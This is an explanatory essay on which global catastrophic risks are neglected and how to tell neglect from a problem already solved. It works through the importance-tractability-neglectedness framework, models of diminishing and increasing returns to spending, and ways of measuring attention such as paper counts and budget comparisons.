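# Which global catastrophic risks are neglected, and how to tell neglect from a problem already solved

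## What is a global catastrophic risk, and what does it mean to call one neglected?

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms human life across the world. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroid impacts and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Governments spend heavily to reduce some of these risks and leave others to small groups of specialists. People who want to reduce such risks often look for the neglected ones, because they expect a little extra effort to achieve more where few others are working. But few people may be working on a risk either because the world has overlooked it or because earlier work has already dealt with it, and nobody can tell which from the size of a budget alone.

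### Where the line falls

No agreed threshold separates a global catastrophe from a lesser disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, excludes an earthquake that kills 10,000 people, includes a pandemic that kills 10 million or a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and leaves the range between open. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, treats the upper figures as the approximate minimum. Many writers now use a much higher threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) reserves the term for events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm. A tenth of today's roughly eight billion people is about 800 million deaths, eighty times the 2008 figure.

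The choice matters more than it may seem. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, collected estimates for the deadliest events on record:

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |
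| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |

All four pass the 10 million threshold, and three of them happened within a single lifetime. Only the Black Death passes the one-tenth threshold, barely by some estimates, and it spared whole continents. A forecaster can therefore use past cases to work out a rough frequency for the lower threshold, but has almost no cases to count for the higher one.

Existential risk is a narrower idea, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Some outcomes that leave people alive also seem about as bad: a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild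 an advanced civilisation, a worldwide tyranny that never ends, or climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed.

Permanence is hard to judge in advance, which blurs the boundary. Greaves points out that a world dictatorship that looks unshakeable may collapse after thirty years, and on one natural definition it would then not have been an existential catastrophe. Beckstead, who wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raises the opposite possibility, that a catastrophe that seems temporary could prove permanent. He thinks humanity would more likely than not recover from an event that killed hundreds of millions, but historians disagree about what caused the progress of the last few centuries, so nobody can be sure that it would resume. He also thinks such an event is far more probable than extinction, and concludes that the two threaten the long-run future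 to a roughly similar degree, with AI as a possible exception.

Suppose, for illustration, that a century carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe of that size, and that one such catastrophe in twenty leads to permanent decline. The chance of losing the future this way is then 0.5%, which matters as much as a 0.5% risk of direct extinction. If only one in a thousand leads to permanent decline, the chance falls to 0.01%, and extinction is nearly all that matters. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Beckstead quotes on the opposing side, leans towards the second view. He argues that people are adaptable, that some would survive in stocked bunkers, and that a hostile machine intelligence is unusual in that it could hunt down the survivors. Someone who cares only about extinction will disregard most of the money that governments spend on ordinary pandemics, and will therefore consider pandemic risk much more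 neglected than someone who counts all of it.

### Probability times harm

Baum gives the standard definition of the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its magnitude, which is the expected loss. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives an example in which the Earth has 10 billion people in the middle of this century and there is a 3% chance that a catastrophe kills them all. The expected loss is 300 million deaths.

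The 300 million deaths in this example are an average over possible futures. There is a 97% chance that nobody dies and a 3% chance that everybody does. Averaging makes it possible to compare rare disasters with steady causes of death such as malaria, and to value small reductions in risk. A project that lowered the chance from 3% to 2.9% would prevent 10 million expected deaths, although nobody could identify a person it had saved. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts the generations who would never be born, and argues that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk are then worth an enormous amount.

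A tenfold error in the probability of an event makes its expected loss wrong by a factor of ten, and for events without precedent that probability is a judgement. 80,000 Hours concedes that the specialists who supply these estimates probably tend to overestimate the risk, since people often enter the field because they already think the danger is great.

### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

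Expected loss measures how big a danger is, but a donor also needs to know whether money can reduce it and how much others already spend on it. The practice of asking these three questions together comes from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. GiveWell had hypothesized that philanthropists differ in what they achieve mainly because of the causes they choose, and that they ask the fewest critical questions about that choice. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) then said he hoped to find causes where philanthropic money and presence were "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities" of the problem. Climate change and near-Earth asteroid detection were among the first causes his team looked into.

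GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a mathematical version of the framework in late 2014, according to the *ITN framework* entry on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours adopted that version and spread it among its readers.

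80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines importance, which it calls scale, as the good that would come from solving a problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. A problem scores higher on neglectedness when fewer dollars or workers already go to it. Multiplying the three factors gives an estimate of marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or worker.

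### Two meanings of one word

Karnofsky's sentence and the 80,000 Hours formula treat neglect differently. The formula uses an absolute quantity, such as dollars a year or the number of full-time staff. Karnofsky was describing a ratio, because he wanted causes that received little for their size and promise. GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) likewise refers to issues that seemed "underinvested in" given their importance and tractability. "Shortfall" is the clearest name for the gap between what people spend on a problem and what would be justified.

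Both meanings are still in use, sometimes in the same passage. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* asks whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources", which is about shortfall, and then prefers causes that receive less attention, which is about amounts. Its examples show the difference. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death. Tuberculosis looks short of money by that comparison, yet $800 million is a large research budget by most standards. Lead poisoning is neglected in both senses. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and it drew only about $10–15 million a year from philanthropy before Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated fund in 2024.

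Mixing the meanings of "neglected" leads to double counting. Suppose a donor calls tuberculosis neglected because its funding is low for its death toll, then also gives it credit for that death toll under importance. The donor has counted the same deaths twice. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as a reason to prefer its stricter version. The absolute measure avoids this problem but doesn't show how much funding would be enough.

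*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines neglectedness even more broadly, as the good that an additional person would do by working on the problem. This is marginal value, so neglected problems reward extra work by definition. Whether they do is a factual question, which we can ask only if neglectedness means the resources now going to a problem. "Neglectedness" is best kept for that meaning, and "shortfall" for the gap.

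Climate change shows why a single word cannot describe both how much is spent on a problem and how far that spending falls short. According to the same post, climate-related spending was about $600 billion in 2020, which makes the field crowded by any absolute measure. The shortfall may still be very large. If the avoidable damage would justify spending $2 trillion a year (an invented figure), the gap would be $1.4 trillion, many times the entire budget of most other causes. But the size of the gap doesn't show that the next million dollars would do much good, since the people already spending the $600 billion have presumably taken many of the best opportunities.

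Spending on a problem as broad as climate change is also uneven. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the possibility that warming leads to worldwide collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". According to the University of Cambridge's summary, the outcomes they want scientists to study start at the loss of a tenth of humanity, which is also where many authors place the threshold for a global catastrophe. So the part of climate research that matters most for catastrophic risk may have few researchers, even though the field as a whole has many. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argues more generally that a well-funded problem can contain approaches that hardly anyone is trying. But 80,000 Hours warns that anyone can make a cause look neglected by defining it narrowly enough.

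### Two problems at $10 million a year

Suppose two problems each receive $10 million a year. No government or large foundation has ever taken up the first. The second is a disease that health workers wiped out a generation ago, and its $10 million pays for laboratories that watch for its return. Both get the same neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale because they have the same budget, but another $10 million might transform the first problem and would probably achieve very little on the second.

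The two problems differ in residual risk, the danger that remains after the work done so far. If each began with an expected loss of 8 million deaths a century, and past work removed 99% of the second, then 8 million expected deaths remain from the first and 80,000 from the second. A donor who rates the disease by its original risk will overstate its importance a hundredfold. The $10 million may still be among the best-spent money in public health if the laboratories are what keeps the disease from coming back. In that case, cutting it could be a disaster, even though adding to it would do little.

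80,000 Hours considers neglectedness a good sign only when others avoid a problem for bad reasons. It is reasonable to leave a problem alone if it has already been solved, and sometimes if it is too difficult. For example, only a few institutes study the basic causes of ageing, and one explanation is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

Case counts largely show whether a disease has been controlled or neglected, but rare catastrophes leave no such record. If a danger strikes once in a thousand years on average, most centuries will pass without it even if nobody has tried to reduce it, so a long quiet spell doesn't show whether the problem was solved or ignored. To tell them apart, one has to look at the work itself: what people did, how it lowered the risk, how much danger is left, and who keeps it low.

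Four dangers make good test cases. A large enough asteroid or comet could strike the Earth and destroy civilisation, and astronomers search the sky for such objects and calculate their paths. Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, which increases the number of governments that could start a nuclear war by choice or by mistake. Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease to kill or terrify people, and the worst version involves a germ altered to be more contagious and more deadly. AI risk is the chance that people lose control of very capable AI systems, or that a small group uses them to seize power or to kill on a vast scale.

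## How much more does effort achieve on a problem that few people work on?

A donor choosing among asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered germs and AI wants to know what the next dollar would achieve on each. Nobody can observe that directly, so people estimate it from importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is usually the easiest of the three to measure, which tempts people to rely on it. How well it predicts what the next dollar would achieve depends on how progress responds to money.

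### How the units cancel

80,000 Hours writes each of its three factors as a ratio:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale (importance) | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Solvability (tractability) | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the three fractions cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of work on the problem.

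Suppose a hypothetical danger has an expected toll of 1 million deaths and a $50 million budget for reducing it, and doubling that budget would remove 10% of the danger. Each percentage point removed prevents 10,000 expected deaths. If the benefit is spread evenly over the doubling, each 1% increase in the budget removes 0.1 percentage points. Another $1 million raises the budget by 2%, so it prevents 10,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 2,000 expected deaths, at $500 each.

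Solvability is the hardest of the three numbers to guess. 80,000 Hours at first scored it by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced the present definition, which is based on the effect of doubling resources. According to the announcement, a doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only an additional 1% where progress is slow. Two problems can therefore differ a hundredfold in solvability, enough to cancel a hundredfold difference in spending.

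### Why each doubling might achieve the same amount

Suppose that every doubling of spending removes the same share t of the problem. If spending rises from a starting level R₀ to R, the share solved along the way is

S(R) = t × log₂(R/R₀) = t × ln(R/R₀) / ln 2.

The derivative of this, t/(R ln 2), is the share of the problem that the next dollar removes. With t at 10% and R at $50 million, the next $1 million removes about 0.29% of the problem, or 2,900 deaths in the example above. The earlier figure of 2,000 was lower because it was an average over the whole doubling, and the first dollars of a doubling remove more than the last.

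Because R is the only term in the denominator, an extra dollar achieves a hundred times as much on a problem with $1 million behind it as on one with $100 million, provided that t and importance are the same for both. This result is the whole case for looking at budgets, and its main weakness is that t may not be the same. The curve also fails at both ends. It implies an infinite return on the first dollar, and if each doubling of spending solves 10% of the problem, it implies that nothing is left to solve after ten doublings, when spending has grown about a thousandfold.

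*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defended the pattern for the range in between. Cotton-Barratt had earlier argued that, for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose a problem will cost between $1 million and $1,024 million to solve, and the true cost is equally likely to fall within any of the ten doublings in that range. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from $512 million to $1,024 million, which costs 512 times as much.

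Those are the odds before anyone starts. If $32 million has already been spent without success, the answer must lie in one of the five remaining doublings. The next doubling costs another $32 million and has a 20% chance of finding the answer, or about 0.6% per million dollars, compared with 10% per million at the outset. The old unsolved problem is still a worse bet than a new one of equal importance, but by a factor of 16 rather than the 32 given by the simple formula.

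Cotton-Barratt then extended the idea from single problems to whole fields. His "law of logarithmic returns" is the claim that results in an area with many disparate problems will tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources "over a reasonable range". He applies it mainly to research, but also to lobbying for a set of related policy changes and to successive improvements in an industry. The individual problems should be one-off and not too similar.

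A field might have ten equally valuable problems that cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and so on up to $512 million to solve. People who start with the cheapest will have solved one problem after spending $1 million, two after $3 million, three after $7 million and all ten after $1,023 million. After the first few, each new success requires roughly doubling total spending. This happens only because people solve the cheapest problems first. If nobody could tell in advance which were cheap, people would work on them in a random order, and the number solved would rise roughly in line with spending.

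Cotton-Barratt cites evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in unit costs as an industry produces more), quality of life, and the historical progress of research. In most of these areas, people can count results as they arrive. Work to prevent a nuclear war or a man-made pandemic rarely produces countable results, so the case for applying the logarithmic law to catastrophic risks is mainly theoretical. How well the law fits also depends on whether one measures progress as a percentage or as an absolute number. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes far more researchers than it did in the 1970s, which looks like steeply diminishing returns, but each doubling now adds vastly more transistors.

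### When the crowded problem is the better one

Even if returns diminish everywhere, the problem with less money may be the worse choice. Let the share solved be

S(R) = 1 − exp(−R/c),

where c describes the size of the job. Spending c solves about 63% of the problem, and each further c removes the same fraction of whatever is left. The next dollar removes exp(−R/c)/c. Now compare two invented problems, each of which would have killed 10 million people in expectation if nobody had done anything:

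| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the job (c) | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Spending so far (R) | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Share solved | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Expected deaths that the next $100,000 prevents | 4.5 | 90 |

Problem B is ten times more crowded than problem A, but a dollar spent on B does about twenty times more good. A donor who compared only the budgets would choose A.

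A would once have been the right choice. When neither problem had any money, the first dollar achieved a thousand times more on A than on B. Spending on A achieved more per dollar than spending on B does today until A had received about $70 million, by which time less than 0.1% of the problem remained. B's returns diminish so slowly that the billionth dollar achieves 90% as much as the first. Learning that B had received only half as much money would therefore hardly change the estimated value of giving it another dollar.

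The three-ratio formula ranks A and B correctly if the person using it estimates solvability at the present level of spending. Doubling the budget would remove less than 0.005% of A and 8.6% of B. The ranking goes wrong if they call A highly solvable because it was once easy to reduce. A similar mistake starts from the correct claim that doubling the budget would remove nearly all of A's remaining danger, but multiplies that share by the 10 million deaths that A originally threatened. This overstates the benefit about 22,000 times. Importance and solvability must both refer to the original problem or both to the residual risk.

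Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a reason to think that reducing an existential risk can be worth a lot even when only a fraction of a percent remains. They measure reliability in "nines": a 90% chance of safety is one nine, and 99.99% is four. If a catastrophe strikes at a constant rate, each extra nine cuts that rate tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. Cutting the risk from 1% per century to 0.1% lengthens the average wait from 100 centuries to 1,000, and another nine makes it 10,000. They conclude that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

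That holds if the danger is the only one. Suppose all other existential risks together add 1% per century. Cutting the first danger from 1% to 0.1% then raises the average wait for a catastrophe from 50 centuries to about 91. The next nine, a cut to 0.01%, raises it to 99, and a further cut to 0.001% adds less than a century. So the argument from nines is a good reason to keep reducing a small existential risk once the larger ones are also small, but while they remain large, it adds little to the case for working on problem A.

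### Slow starts

The logarithmic and exponential curves are both steepest at the beginning. Feng argues that most real returns instead follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Returns can increase at first because some projects need a large investment before they produce anything, people get better with practice, and some technologies and standards become more useful as more people adopt them. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference to the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a difference.

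A simple S-curve is S(R) = R²/(R² + h²), where S(R) is the share of the problem solved, R is total spending, and h is the spending that solves half of the problem. If h is $100 million, the next $100,000 solves about 0.002% of the problem when total spending is $1 million, 0.065% when it is $58 million, and 0.0002% when it is $1 billion. On this curve, donations do the most good in a field of middling size, and a donor who always chose the smallest budget would do about a thirtieth as much good as one who could recognise where the curve is steep.

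Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng places solar near the start of its growth phase, when more investment lowers costs and brings forward the grids and storage that make it more useful. Feng objects that donors following the neglectedness criterion would fund geothermal energy instead. I find this only partly convincing as a guide for donors. Falling costs show that companies learn to produce more cheaply as an industry grows. But companies and governments would probably have made most of those investments anyway, and the figures don't show what an extra million from a charity would add.

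One reply to the general point is that an early grant can carry a field through its lag phase and attract other funders. If it does, some of what they achieve should be credited to the first grant. Increasing returns also can't last, because the chance of a catastrophe can't fall below zero. Feng accepts the usual rule for work that comes in separate units whose benefits add up, such as handing out bed nets against malaria. The objection is strongest for a very small field with high fixed costs, where a modest grant may achieve nothing unless others follow it. A donor considering such a field needs to know the smallest budget on which it could do anything useful.

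### Problems that pay only when someone finishes them

Work on some problems achieves little until it is complete. A treaty that nobody ratifies has little effect, however much work went into the draft, and a vaccine that fails its last trial protects no one. Early work on such problems is worth as much as late work because success needs both, and "the share solved by the next dollar" has no obvious meaning until the work is fully funded.

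Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, bases a critique of effective altruism on this kind of case. He imagines two donors, Alice and Bob. If both fund an ordinary project with diminishing returns, they produce 1 unit of good between them. If both fund a large institutional reform, it succeeds and they produce 2. If they split, the reform fails and the ordinary project yields 0.6. So when both are funding the ordinary project, either one who switches alone reduces the total from 1 to 0.6. Donors like Alice and Bob who look for the easiest gains first may never consider the reform, because neither could pay for it alone. Broi suggests that donors save until they can afford such projects, or pool their money.

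Broi also gives the best reply. Donors seldom know how much effort a reform needs, so they have to go by expected returns. He thinks it may be reasonable to assume that these diminish even where the actual returns come all at once. Whether they do depends on what the donors believe about the cost. Suppose they are sure that a law would take no more than $100 million of campaigning. If they think every amount up to that limit is equally likely, each million adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and past spending doesn't change the value of the next dollar. If their uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, returns follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, and the early money achieves the most. If they are confident that the cost is close to $100 million, the first $50 million adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

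So the reply works for problems that people understand poorly, but not for a project with a known price, such as a factory or a satellite, which is useless if only half of it is built because half the money is missing. Broi doesn't claim to have found a reform that beats the ordinary projects, and he admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find.

### What to count

The formula uses a field's current budget, but earlier spending may have already used up the easy opportunities. Suppose that two fields each spend $10 million a year, and one has done so for fifty years and the other for one year. The older field has spent $500 million in total and the newer one $10 million. If progress is logarithmic in total spending, the next dollar achieves fifty times more in the newer field, even though the annual budgets are the same.

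Current spending is a better guide than total past spending where the effects of work wear off, as they do when the work is mostly upkeep. If a fifth of past effort loses its value every year, because staff leave, equipment ages and governments forget what they agreed, then a steady $10 million a year maintains a stock of useful effort worth about $50 million, whether the programme is thirty years old or sixty. Total past spending matters more for work whose results last much longer, such as a mathematical proof or a catalogue of permanent facts. New technology can also create easy opportunities in an old field, so a long history of spending doesn't prove that none are left.

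The estimate should also include future spending. If governments are about to spend billions on a problem, a donor who acts today may only make the same work happen sooner. That can still be valuable if the disaster could happen in the meantime, but it differs from solving a problem that would otherwise have stayed unsolved, and a budget for the current year doesn't distinguish the two. A budget also doesn't show whether people are working against each other. For example, campaigns for and against nuclear power both count as spending on climate change.

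People and money should also be counted separately. Feng points out that a field can be rich and still lack the specialists it needs, because money moves quickly and skills take years to acquire. Suppose that a field's effective effort is the square root of its funding multiplied by its number of workers, and that returns to this effort are logarithmic. Then the value of one more worker depends on how many workers there are already, but not on the funding. Someone looking for a job should therefore look at a field's staff numbers and a donor at its funding, and the same field can be neglected for one of them and crowded for the other.

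### Neglect as a warning

Other funders may have looked at a problem and decided against it. If they all shared a donor's values, knew as much as the donor, and moved their money to wherever it did the most good, the next dollar would end up doing the same amount of good on every problem they funded. With logarithmic returns, each problem's budget would then be proportional to its importance times t. A problem with a tenth of another's budget would also have a tenth of that product, so the next dollar would do no more good there. Problems would get no money only if even their first dollar would do less good than that. A donor looking for neglected problems would therefore find only ones where a dollar did as much good as elsewhere, or less.

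The usual reply is that real funders are not like this. Most governments care mainly about their own citizens, and companies about what they can sell. People who will be born in two hundred years can't vote or buy anything, although on Bostrom's view they account for most of what is at stake. But this reply has to be defended for each problem separately, because funders who share only some of a donor's values still know things that the donor doesn't. If two causes look equally promising and one has ten times the money, part of the gap may come from prejudice and part from someone having tried the less-funded cause and failed.

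It helps to look for a cause of neglect that has nothing to do with whether the work would succeed. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several for AI research. A problem is more likely to be neglected if few researchers have the skills for it, if it concerns rare but extreme events, if the harm falls on people outside the market, if it lies far in the future, or if colleagues don't consider it respectable. All of these would keep people away from a problem they could solve. If solving a problem would make someone rich or famous and few people work on it, it is probably just hard, as many scientists believe ageing is.

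The cause also affects how long the neglect will last. People who overlook a danger because it is remote may pay attention when it comes closer, and a small effort might be enough to get them started. People who don't care about the victims are harder to persuade, so those problems may need outside support for as long as they exist.

### Can tractability do the work alone?

Some critics would drop neglectedness as a separate factor. They argue that because the terms in the three ratios cancel, anyone who can fill in all three already knows the good done per dollar and doesn't need to split it into factors. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has proposed a version that defines tractability as the share of a problem that one more dollar would solve. Existing spending is then one of many influences on tractability, which also include political opposition, the incentives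 to solve the problem, and how many parties would have to cooperate.

Under the proposal, an analyst first ranks problems by dividing each one's importance by its current resources, then compares the other influences on tractability as if the problems were equally neglected, and finally judges whether those influences are strong enough to change the ranking. The method does not combine scores into a single number, and its supporters accept that it will often leave the order of two causes uncertain. They would skip the exercise when someone can estimate directly what a grant would achieve. For example, a charity that distributes bed nets can estimate its cost per life saved without knowing what the world spends on malaria.

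This advice is sensible for projects with good data. For dangers without precedent, its critics fairly reply that people may be able to guess how much doubling the resources would achieve even when they have no idea what $1,000 would achieve. The ratio of importance to resources is also misleading when resources are close to zero. A single poor person whom no charity has reached would count as an entirely neglected cause with an infinite score, even though helping that person costs as much as helping anyone else. It is also hard to judge how tractable a field would be at a different level of funding.

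The two versions are mathematically equivalent, because the share of a problem that one more dollar solves equals the share solved per proportional increase in spending, divided by current spending. They differ in which quantity a person has to guess. If returns are close to logarithmic, doubling spending has about the same effect as a field grows, so one guess stays usable for a long time and only the budget figure needs updating. If returns follow the curves of problems A and B, the guess goes out of date as the work proceeds. The Founders Pledge method would also start by ranking A ten times above B, and questions about opposition and incentives wouldn't reveal that A is almost solved, so a person using it has to ask separately how much of the problem is left.

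### When everyone follows the same advice

A newcomer choosing a career can treat the rest of the field as fixed, but a large foundation can't. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the framework is meant for choices on the margin, and that whole fields, their leading thinkers and grantmakers should not be guided by it. If a whole community abandons its crowded problems, those problems become the neglected ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own rough ratings of AI safety research give transparency, the study of what happens inside AI models, the highest mark for importance and the lowest for neglectedness. One researcher might reasonably choose something else, but it would be foolish for everyone to do so.

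If two fields are equally important and each doubling of funding solves 10% of the problem, the next dollar does ten times more good in a field with $10 million than in one with $100 million. But if a foundation that controlled all the money responded by moving $90 million to the smaller field, it would gain nothing, because the two fields would have swapped budgets. Moving only $45 million would leave each field with $55 million. The smaller field would gain about 2.5 doublings and the larger one would lose about 0.9, for a net gain of 16% of a problem.

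This suggests that Hendrycks and Mazeika are too strict about grantmakers. The foundation mistakenly used the value of the first dollar for all 90 million, and it could have avoided this by recalculating as the money moved. Many grantmakers are also small compared with the fields they fund, so the ordinary calculation works for them. The warning applies fully to people whose advice thousands follow, since they may not notice how much they have already changed the budgets they started from.

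Hendrycks and Mazeika describe another common mistake, dismissing a problem as soon as you learn that other people are interested in it. They suspect this happens because neglectedness is often the easiest factor to estimate. A problem with ten times the usual spending but twenty times the usual solvability is still the better choice, but excluding every field above some budget would rule it out.

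### When low spending is good evidence

A difference in budgets is most informative when it is much larger than any likely difference in solvability. If doubling the spending on a problem solves somewhere between 1% and 100% of it in most cases, then a tenfold gap in spending is weak evidence about which of two equally important problems would benefit more from extra effort, while a ten-thousandfold gap is strong evidence. But a problem that is nearly finished can fall far outside that range. Doubling the spending would solve less than 0.005% of problem A, about 1,900 times less than it would solve of problem B, which outweighs even a thousandfold gap in spending. An estimate of the residual risk therefore has to come before the comparison of budgets and rest on other evidence.

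There should also be a known reason why others stay away, and it should be one that would apply even if the problem were solvable. Someone must already have paid the field's start-up costs, or a donor must be able to pay them. No large funder should be about to enter the field, unless acting sooner has value in itself. The new money should be small compared with existing funding, or else the donor should recalculate as the money is spent.

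Where most of this holds, low spending is a good reason to examine a problem before others, but it matters less as the examination goes on. Once someone has a credible estimate of what a particular grant would achieve, and of what would happen without it, knowing the world's total spending on the problem adds little.

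## Which catastrophic risks receive the least attention, and how is attention measured?

Governments rarely sort their spending by catastrophe, so anyone comparing budgets has to piece them together from programmes with other names. Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, reported in *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* (2004) that nobody had estimated how much of American research spending, then about $120 billion a year, went towards protection against catastrophes. He did have a figure for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, which rose from $571 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003.

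When budget figures are missing, analysts count workers, academic papers, news stories or survey answers instead. The results depend heavily on what they decide to include.

### Counting papers

In August 2012, Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, gives his totals as 900 and fewer than 50. *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, a Popular Science article, called his complaint wrong-headed because somebody will devote a lifetime to any topic that exists. That is a fair defense of dung beetle research, which takes nothing away from research on extinction, but it doesn't explain why so few people had devoted their careers to studying extinction.

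The beetles' lead also depends on the search terms. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a 2019 forum post, repeated the comparison in Google Scholar for work published since 2018. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction count to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. When the search excluded entries that Google Scholar lists only as citations, the beetle count fell to 1,080, below the count for extinction. But many of the papers counted under extinction were about other subjects.

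More recent counts use the field's own terms. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) searched two databases for the field's two main phrases. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched a third database, including the full text of documents where possible.

| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" | Counted by |
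|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, to 2024 | 244 | 76 | Sundaram and Mani |
| Scopus, to 2024 | 455 | 131 | Sundaram and Mani |
| OpenAlex, July 2024 | 3,437 for either phrase | (same total) | Jehn and colleagues |

The largest total is more than ten times the smallest, although everyone searched for the same phrases. Some of the 3,437 documents mention catastrophe only in passing, and some use "existential risk" for a patient's illness or a threat to a single industry. On the other hand, Sundaram and Mani point out that much of the field's work appears in reports, online forums and shared documents, which academic databases miss. The trend is more reliable than the totals. Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, so the field has grown a great deal since Bostrom's count.

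Jehn and colleagues also sorted the literature into ten clusters according to which sources the papers cite. AI, climate change, pandemics and food security each have a cluster. Volcanoes, solar storms, totalitarian rule and nuclear weapons do not, although scholars have studied nuclear weapons intensively since 1945. Most of those scholars don't call their subject a global catastrophic risk, a phrase that came into use in 2008, so this kind of search misses their work, as it misses a volcanologist's work on magma. The missing clusters therefore show which risks the people who use the phrase have not specialised in, but they are weak evidence of how much work exists elsewhere.

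### Ice cream and restaurants

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, prefers comparisons with consumer spending. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it (reported in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*). The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018. He also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has a budget of $1.4 million a year, about half what an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run.

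People repeat the ice cream comparison in broader forms. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) applied it to all spending on preventing existential risks, and NTI's *Risky Business* quotes Ord applying it to everything that secures humanity's "long-term potential". Climate spending alone is about ten times the size of the ice cream market, so these broader versions are true only if most of that money is excluded. Excluding it can be defended because most climate spending isn't aimed at preventing extinction or permanent collapse, but the comparison then depends mainly on what one chooses to count.

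The comparison also doesn't show how much the world should spend, because the amount people spend on dessert has no bearing on what another dollar of safety work would achieve. It does show that the world could afford to spend more, since $60 billion is about $8 a person.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has objected that one essay overstated how neglected these risks are. The essay claimed that other global catastrophic risks were in the position climate change would be in, or a worse one, if society spent $1 million on it instead of $1 trillion and only a few hundred people thought it important. Shulman replied that in surveys, many members of the public and many experts call nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI important problems. Governments devote enormous attention and resources to nuclear proliferation, and they have spent billions on biodefence, though some of it badly.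 He attributes the tiny budget of the Biological Weapons Convention largely to the difficulty of getting governments to agree, which donors can't fix with money. When he replied, two large philanthropic funds were also spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks.

The essay's author accepted these points. Shulman still considers the underinvestment absurd, especially for pandemics and AI, so the dispute was about how large it is. The size matters to anyone who uses a budget to predict marginal value because, with logarithmic returns, mistaking a $1 billion budget for $1 million inflates the estimate a thousandfold.

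### Work done for other reasons

Much of the work that reduces a catastrophic risk has another purpose. Fournier, Sandri and colleagues (2026), in a presentation for the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories, say that observatories serve nearby communities, emergency managers, airlines, central governments and neighbouring countries. An observatory that protects a town from lava may also give the first warning of an eruption that will cool the whole planet, so it is unclear whether its budget should count as spending on global catastrophic risk.

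Suppose that specialists in global volcanic risk spend $5 million a year, ordinary observatories spend $200 million, and each observatory dollar reduces the global danger a tenth as much as a specialist dollar. (These figures are invented.) The effective budget is then $25 million a year. An analyst who counts only the specialists' spending will make the field look five times more neglected than it is, and one who counts all the spending will make it look about eight times less neglected. Nobody knows the true discount, but stating a guess is better than implicitly giving observatory spending no weight or full weight.

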